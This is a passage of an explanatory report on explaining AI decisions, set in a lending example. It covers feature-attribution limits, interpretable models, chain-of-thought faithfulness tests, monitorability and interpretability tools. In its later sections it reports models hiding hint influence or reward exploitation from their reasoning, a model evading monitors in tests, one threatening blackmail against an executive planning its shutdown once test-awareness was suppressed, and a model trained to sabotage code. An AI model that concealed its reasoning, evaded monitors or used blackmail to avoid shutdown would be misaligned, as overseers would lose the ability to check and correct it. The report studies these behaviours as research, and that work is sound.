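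|---|---|---|
| High | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both models give low-income applicants an average refusal probability of 0.30. If their predictions are the same for everyone else, they match on all four probabilities in the worked example, and SHAP assigns 0.35 to income and 0.25 to debt in both. However, cutting the applicant's debt from high to medium would barely lower the refusal probability under model A but would reduce it to 0.20 under model B.

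Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covering every scoring method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the output and an average or baseline output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a flexible class, such as neural networks of moderate size. It does not apply to a simple weighted sum, for which most scoring methods give the right answer.

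Imagine that someone uses the scores to judge whether lowering a feature would lower the output. The judgement has a sensitivity, which is the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and a specificity, which is the chance of saying no when the answer is no. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule with a sensitivity of 70% therefore has a specificity of at most 30%. A person who said yes at random 70% of the time would do equally well.

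A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each they trained ten networks, took 20 test cases, computed the scores, and compared them with how the network's output changed when they moved a feature up or down. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the network's local slope did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but not reliably, and no method did well on the images.

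This tests something SHAP scores do not measure. A positive score for debt means that this applicant's debt raises the output compared with the average. It does not mean that a little more debt would raise it further, but people do read the scores that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

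They propose choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. The lender could rerun the application with £500 less debt, then £1,000 less, and so on until the decision changed. Checking many features at once takes more runs. For a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether it is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real effects found.

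The lender can then tell the applicant that, say, £1,000 less debt would have led to approval. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that this is enough. The smallest change that would win approval may not be the easiest one for a given person, and a lender who knows something relevant that is missing from the data still can't tell how much it should alter the score. But such a statement answers the applicant's question, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

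*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can also fail when features are correlated, even on very simple functions with one correlated group. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the lender, a group might be salary, bonus and hours worked.

### Image explanations that survive a random network

Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that checking whether a map picks out the right object is a poor test of the map, though people tend to rely on it. They randomised the learned weights of trained image classifiers one layer after another, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so a map that explains what the network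 learned should change a lot. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps before and after the randomisation. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. Adebayo and colleagues obtained similar pictures from an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline came from the photograph.

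*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. A method's failure on one kind of image therefore may not carry over to others. Passing also proves little, because a map can depend on the trained network and still leave out most of what matters. In an example from Rudin, the maps for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute look essentially the same. They show where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network used them.

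### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had received two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first explanation and against it in the second.

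Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. They measured how often two methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order, and gave them the same sign. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, which is closer to the lender's case. It was severe on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. The exception was LIME and Kernel SHAP on images divided into patches, where their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90.

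Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the applicant with an average. Both can be right, since a small change in a feature may barely affect the prediction even when the feature's current value moves it far from the average. But users do not seem to choose between methods on this basis. In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues found that in 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to resolve the conflict. A lender could also run all six methods and send the applicant whichever explanation sounded best.

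Even a single method can give different explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the classifier the same and changed only how the data recorded age, from exact numbers to bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP scores changed greatly while the class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, which suggests that it is safer to report the main factors than their exact scores. When Patel repeated the calculation, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its explanation of a deterministic network may differ between runs unless the user fixes the random draws.

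Researchers still have no agreed way to decide which explanation method is right, since the true explanation of a complex model is usually unavailable for comparison. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) suggests plotting each feature's scores against its values across many cases, drawing a curve through the points, and judging the method by the predictor built from these curves.

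### Models that people can read

Rudin responds to these problems by recommending readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explanations of opaque ones. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she argues that a perfect post-hoc explanation could replace the model, so actual explanations must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of applicants, the reader may not know whether a given applicant is among the other 10%.

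The lender could check whether the two match for a particular applicant, but an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. COMPAS's effects on Black defendants may be objectionable either way, but a defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know which factors produced it.

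She compares COMPAS with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

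CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

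The list's rules explain each prediction, and the same inputs always produce the same result. The rules also show what would change a prediction. For example, the list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but would not if that person had only one. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error, compared with about 3% of cases for a list with three inputs.

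The list can still be unfair even though people can read it. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but not a 19-year-old woman with no record. A judge can see this immediately and refuse to use the rule, which is an advantage over a hidden model with the same flaw. The rules may also mislead people about causes. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, including for credit screening, warns that such rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and that people should not treat their thresholds as causal without checking them against expert knowledge.

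### Whether readable models are less accurate

Lundberg and Lee assumed that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be readable, at least when the data have meaningful features. On the Broward County data, the rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. This comparison alone is not very persuasive, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys and it is not a modern machine-learning model. But Rudin cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did about as well as readable ones at predicting reoffending.

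Rudin's evidence from lending is closer to the imaginary case. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable model that adds up separate contributions from its features, and they won one of the prizes. She reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

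Readable models can end up more accurate because they help people find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple ones.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalised additive models, which add one curve per feature, compete well with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. They lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complicated combinations of features. The worked example contains a simple combination, in which low income and high debt together raise the probability of refusal far more than they do separately. A designer can add a term for one such pair and keep the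 model readable, but nobody could read a model with hundreds of these terms.

On tabular data, the main alternatives to neural networks are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on such data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, but a sum of hundreds of trees is hardly readable. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that neural networks have begun to compete with boosted trees, and that the strongest performers on smaller tables are pre-trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models), which are hard to interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be readable. It matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two datasets but fell behind TabR, an opaque network, on two others. Some of these comparisons use figures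 from other papers with different training procedures, so small differences mean little.

Readable models also take more effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables and found that those that search for the simplest possible model take much longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra time is worth it when a mistake could put someone in prison.

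The lender can settle most of this by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing their errors. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. If the readable model is one percentage point less accurate, it will make 1,000 more mistakes per 100,000 applications, and the lender would still have to weigh those mistakes against the errors that staff and applicants could catch by reading the model.

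### Many equally accurate models

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate readable models to exist:

1. When data are limited, many different models predict almost equally well.
2. A large and varied set of models probably contains some simple ones.
3. So there is often a readable model that is about as accurate as the best black box.

She calls the set of nearly equally good models the Rashomon set. She supports the first premise by pointing out that very different algorithms often get similar results on the same data. She acknowledges that the second premise is a conjecture. The size of the set depends on the problem. The argument is weaker when there is a lot of data and the outcome depends on fine detail, because the data can separate good models from slightly worse ones. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may be computationally hard.

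If the argument works, it raises a new difficulty, because two rule lists could be equally accurate overall but refuse different people. An applicant can see which rule led to her refusal, but the rules don't explain why the lender chose that list over another that would have accepted her. Rudin notes that a small change to the data can lead an algorithm to choose a completely different model. She considers this variety of models useful because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But the applicant may get a different answer after the lender retrains the list, even if it always gives her the same answer this year.

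### Images and language

Most of this evidence comes from data in tables, where each column means something to people. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule about one pixel's brightness would be simple but explain nothing. Rudin accepts that there is no clear definition of a readable model for images, and that deep learning has made its largest gains with images.

She describes one partial solution, a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of earlier sparrows. These comparisons determine the label, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a reader who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the match depends on the shape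 of the beak or the colour of the background. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a different kind of classifier, designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes to the result. Its maps changed substantially under Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so they depend on what the network learned.

Replacing a model with a readable one is harder still when the input is language. The lender could plausibly replace its scoring network, because that network works on a table of forty figures. It can't replace the language model that extracts those figures from payslips and employers' letters, because none of the readable models Rudin describes can do this. If the language model mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, the readable model will apply its rules correctly to the wrong figure and give a clear reason for the wrong decision.

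## Written reasoning and internal analysis as explanations of language models

Suppose the lender's language model reports a yearly bonus as monthly pay, and someone wants to know why. They can read the model's chain of thought or ask researchers to analyse the calculations inside the network. Feature scores can also show which words on the payslip mattered, but they have the same weaknesses as they do for other models.

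A chain of thought, unlike a post-hoc explanation, comes before the answer and can affect it. For example, if the model writes that a payment is a yearly bonus, this can change the figure it then reports. But most of the network's computation never appears as text, and the written reasoning may omit the factor that most affected the answer or include steps that had no effect.

### The hint test

Since researchers have no true explanation to compare with a chain of thought, they plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it:

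1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they assume that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

number of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ number of influenced answers

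Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention the cues.

Developers have since built reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two of these models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard sets of exam-style questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. In a further experiment, models that learned during training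 to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints were sentences or tags added to the question, and they changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

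The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

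The models' written reasoning was least likely to mention the kinds of influence that would arise in an ordinary office. For example, if a loan officer adds a note saying he thinks the applicant earns £3,000 a month, the lender's model might use his figure but cite only the payslip in its reasoning.

### How much the test can show

These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgements are identified. For Young's main figures, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the first procedure, probably because reasoning can mention a professor's opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of 12 models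 under the first procedure and first under the second.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. A buyer could reasonably use such rates to compare models tested in the same way, but not to measure how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

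The third step of the test can also go wrong, because a model may switch answers by chance and correctly leave the hint out of its reasoning. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and the models switched to that answer in only 186 of 5,976 runs. The claim about an earlier conversation produced 650 switches. Even if 186 of those were accidental, excluding them would raise the rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint only from 35.5% to about 50%.

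*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option C first. The model then finds a plausible argument for C, writes it down and chooses C because of it. The reasoning correctly describes how the model got from the argument to the answer, but omits why it started with C. Such an explanation may be enough for an applicant who wants to find the step that went wrong, but it is not enough for an auditor who wants to know whether officers' notes are influencing the figures.

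Other tests avoid planted hints. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning. They found that the dependence varied a lot between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time, so at least one of the arguments is a rationalisation. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but were not entirely faithful.

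Many users see only the final answer, never the chain of thought. Young searched chains of thought and final answers for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The final answers may also have left out most of the reasoning because they were short. Either way, a lender that wants to investigate errors should keep the chain of thought, because the final answer often lacks the evidence it needs.

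### Incomplete reasoning can still expose misconduct

Detecting misconduct requires less from a chain of thought than explaining a decision does. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend automated monitors that read models' reasoning and flag suspicious passages, so that developers can block an action or examine it more closely. They accept that chains of thought are incomplete, but note that models often write down plans to cheat or sabotage a task. For example, an agent that has followed malicious instructions on a web page may write that it is transferring money because the website told it to.

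Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect some of the important reasoning to appear in a model's written reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only as a written token, which the network takes as input at the next step. A calculation with too many successive steps to fit in the layers must therefore pass through the text. They conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks the chain of thought is the model's working memory. People can usually read it because models learn to write from human language.

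On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they do not need to. Monitors can use this reasoning, but it is less dependable because later training may stop models from writing it out. It is also unclear how many of the most serious harms would require difficult reasoning.

To see how incomplete reasoning can be useful, imagine that the lender uses an AI agent to make payments and that one session in 100 includes an unauthorised payment. The chain of thought gives this away in only 20% of those sessions, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. After a flag, the probability of an unauthorised payment is

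(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 17%

That probability is high enough to justify having someone review the session. If the monitor raises no flag, the probability falls only from 1% to about 0.8%, so the lender would be wrong to treat an unflagged session as safe.

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose this source of evidence. Training that rewards only correct answers gives models little incentive to make their reasoning look good, which may be why the reasoning is often revealing. But a lot of such training might cause the text to drift away from readable English. Training that rewards the reasoning for being short or inoffensive might make it less faithful. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show chains of thought to users, because developers who do so might feel pressure to make the reasoning look safe. Similarly,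 if a lender asked its supplier for more presentable reasoning, the reasoning could become less informative.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". In tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to do so.

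OpenAI says these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The lower count is reassuring only if the flags do not depend much on the chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would flag a model less often if its reasoning looked less incriminating, even if its actions were no better. Counting harmful actions directly, for instance from records of the files the model changed, would avoid this problem.

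Some of Astra's reasoning may not appear as text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times. This allows longer calculations between written tokens, which weakens the argument that hard reasoning has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues had named this kind of architecture as a threat to monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, criticised The Information, which broke the story, for causing undue alarm. He and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline in monitorability to the architecture.

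### Tracing a calculation inside the network

Researchers can also study a model's calculations without relying on anything it writes about them. One difficulty is that a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons means little to a reader. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use a method called circuit tracing to deal with this. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked:

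1. They train a replacement model to imitate the neurons of the original. Its units, which they also call features, are active less often than neurons and are easier to interpret. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million of them.
2. They look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement model's internal numbers differ from the original's. They cannot interpret these corrections, but the size of the corrections shows how much the features leave out.
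4. They calculate how strongly the active features affect each other and the output, remove the weak connections and group similar features. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
5. They suppress or insert features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

When Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also shows a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

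The last step of the method is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output in a different way than the original model does. Even the interventions need careful interpretation, since some of their internal effects match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the original model's output.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

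Haiku answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. Circuit tracing found two main parallel paths. One uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is about 92. The other handles only the last digits. It contains something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combines "about 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95.

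Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method, taught in schools, correctly gives 95, but the graph shows no sign that Haiku used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its parameters until its answers were correct.

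*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language model grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Haiku's reply is easy to follow and leaves out no step, so it would presumably score well on both, and checks like these would not reveal the problem.

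Still, the example is weaker evidence against chains of thought than it may seem. Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If a model writes out the carrying before it gives the sum, those digits can help produce the result. Haiku's explanation is also still useful for checking that 95 is correct, but it would be a poor guide to which sums Haiku is likely to get wrong, because errors in a rough estimate differ from errors in carrying.

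### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In one of their medical examples, a doctor could use the graph to check the model's reasoning before relying on it, but in another the graph is unclear. In the first, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chooses visual disturbances. The graph shows that features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, led to this choice, although the prompt never names the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead,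 which fits the other diagnosis it had represented. In the second example, a man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asks about chest pain. The answer would help to separate heart failure from a heart attack, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed those two possibilities.

### Reading words that a model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words that the network's internal state makes it more likely to write, now or later. Let h be the list of numbers that the network holds at some layer. The researchers measure how a small change in h affects the final layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers,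 J. They then compute

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own table for turning the final layer's numbers into a raw score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the formula for choosing a token at temperature 1. The average picks out words that h would promote in many contexts, rather than a word that happens to come next in one text.

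Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the model had used the pattern to work out its answer.

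Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns that the lens can read. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the network's internal activity, but this share does not measure how much of the model's behaviour it explains. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, with about 6% to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space made the new item one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger part outside it.

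Removing the J-space reduced performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. The lender's language model mostly extracts facts from documents, so if the same holds for payslips, the lens will show little about how the model reads them. The lens might be more useful if the lender asked the model to work out from several documents whether an applicant's income is stable.

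The lens can also reveal problems that a behavioural test misses. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant with a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in ordinary runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A tester who saw only the ordinary runs would have learned how the model behaves when it represents a situation as fictional, which may differ from its behaviour in real use. The suppression could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment does not show how often it would threaten blackmail in a real office.

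Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It can detect only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output from roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though Anthropic says Neel Nanda, head of the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. A lender that accesses a model only through a supplier's website can use neither the lens nor circuit tracing, because both require access to the network's internal numbers.

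### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

Interpretability is the study of how trained models work internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that people are right to be concerned that developers do not understand their own AI systems. He compares the goal to an extremely accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model" (quoted in Reece, 2025). Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* reports that he wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

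Amodei also fears that AI systems, unlike ordinary deterministic software, could develop an ability to deceive people through training. Making a trained network deterministic would not remove this danger.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to monitor or evaluate superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still thinks interpretability deserves investment as one of several layers of defence. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now considers interpretability's most ambitious vision probably dead.

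Nanda argues that it is very hard to prove a negative, since researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a network may have missed one. Anthropic's results support this. Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only a quarter of prompts, and most internal activity lies outside the J-space. Researchers could answer the argument by showing that their method would have found a deceptive mechanism if there had been one. They can test this by planting hidden goals in a model and looking for them. Gurnee and colleagues did find words such as "secretly" in a model trained to sabotage code, but a goal that arises by accident may look different from a planted one.

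Amodei and Nanda disagree about whether a complete MRI of a model is realistic, but they disagree less about what to do in the meantime. A method that found 70% of problems would detect most of them, as Amodei hoped, and would be worth using alongside other methods, but it would still fall far short of high reliability. Suppose that internal analysis catches half of the unauthorised payments in the earlier example and the monitor still catches 20%. If the two methods fail independently, 40% of the unauthorised payments get past both. If the monitor catches only payments that internal analysis also catches, 50% get past both, the same as without the monitor.

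Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that the two methods are not fully independent. They trained a model on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. After this training, the lens showed more words such as "honest" even during tasks where nobody asked the model to reflect. The model's dishonesty score on one test also fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers suppressed the new patterns. Both changes were improvements in this case, but the experiment shows that training a model's written reflections can change what the lens displays, so training that made the written reasoning misleading might affect the lens as well.

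## What explanations and proofs do to people's reliance on AI

A loan officer can read a faithful explanation of an AI system's score and still follow the score when it is wrong. Experiments can show whether explanations help people make better decisions, and whether people respond to a certificate or mathematical proof that a system works as specified.

### Separating trust from good decisions

Many experiments ask participants to rate how much they trust a system. The ratings do not show whether the trust helps them. For that, researchers have to measure how often people are right on their own, how often the AI is right on its own, and how often people are right when they have its advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the last figure is

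accuracy of the pair = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its right advice that people follow, and w is the share of its wrong advice that they follow.

Suppose the lender's officers review 100 old applications whose outcomes the lender already knows. On their own they judge 75 correctly, and the network judges 80 correctly. The officers then work with the network's advice, first without explanations and then with them:

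| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 84 | 80 |

The explanations raise trust and cause four more mistakes. The officers no longer do better than the network does by itself. They still do better than they would alone, so a lender that made only that comparison would see an improvement.

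The explanations raised r by 5 percentage points and w by 40. With a more accurate network, one that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would improve the pair's accuracy by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 40 = 2.75 points. An explanation that only makes people more compliant can therefore look useful in an experiment with a very accurate AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. A participant who followed every recommendation would have got a perfect score, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

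### Trust ratings in a loan-approval game

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had people approve or refuse imaginary loan applications with help from two models. One was about 90% accurate, and the other was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomised 40% of the outcomes it learned from. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that participants could question.

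Only 15 people took part, or about four in each condition. If one person in a group of four gives a rating two points higher, the group's average rises by half a point, which is nearly the whole difference between no explanation and the list of features. The paper describes itself as preliminary and relies on participants' self-reports. The software recorded their decisions, but the paper does not report whether explanations made those decisions more accurate.

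Sunny also observed that participants accepted the weaker model more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, and took this as a sign that people value a transparent process. It could equally be a sign of over-reliance, because the model is wrong about one applicant in three and an officer's ability to question it is not a good reason to accept it more.

### Explanations that make people agree

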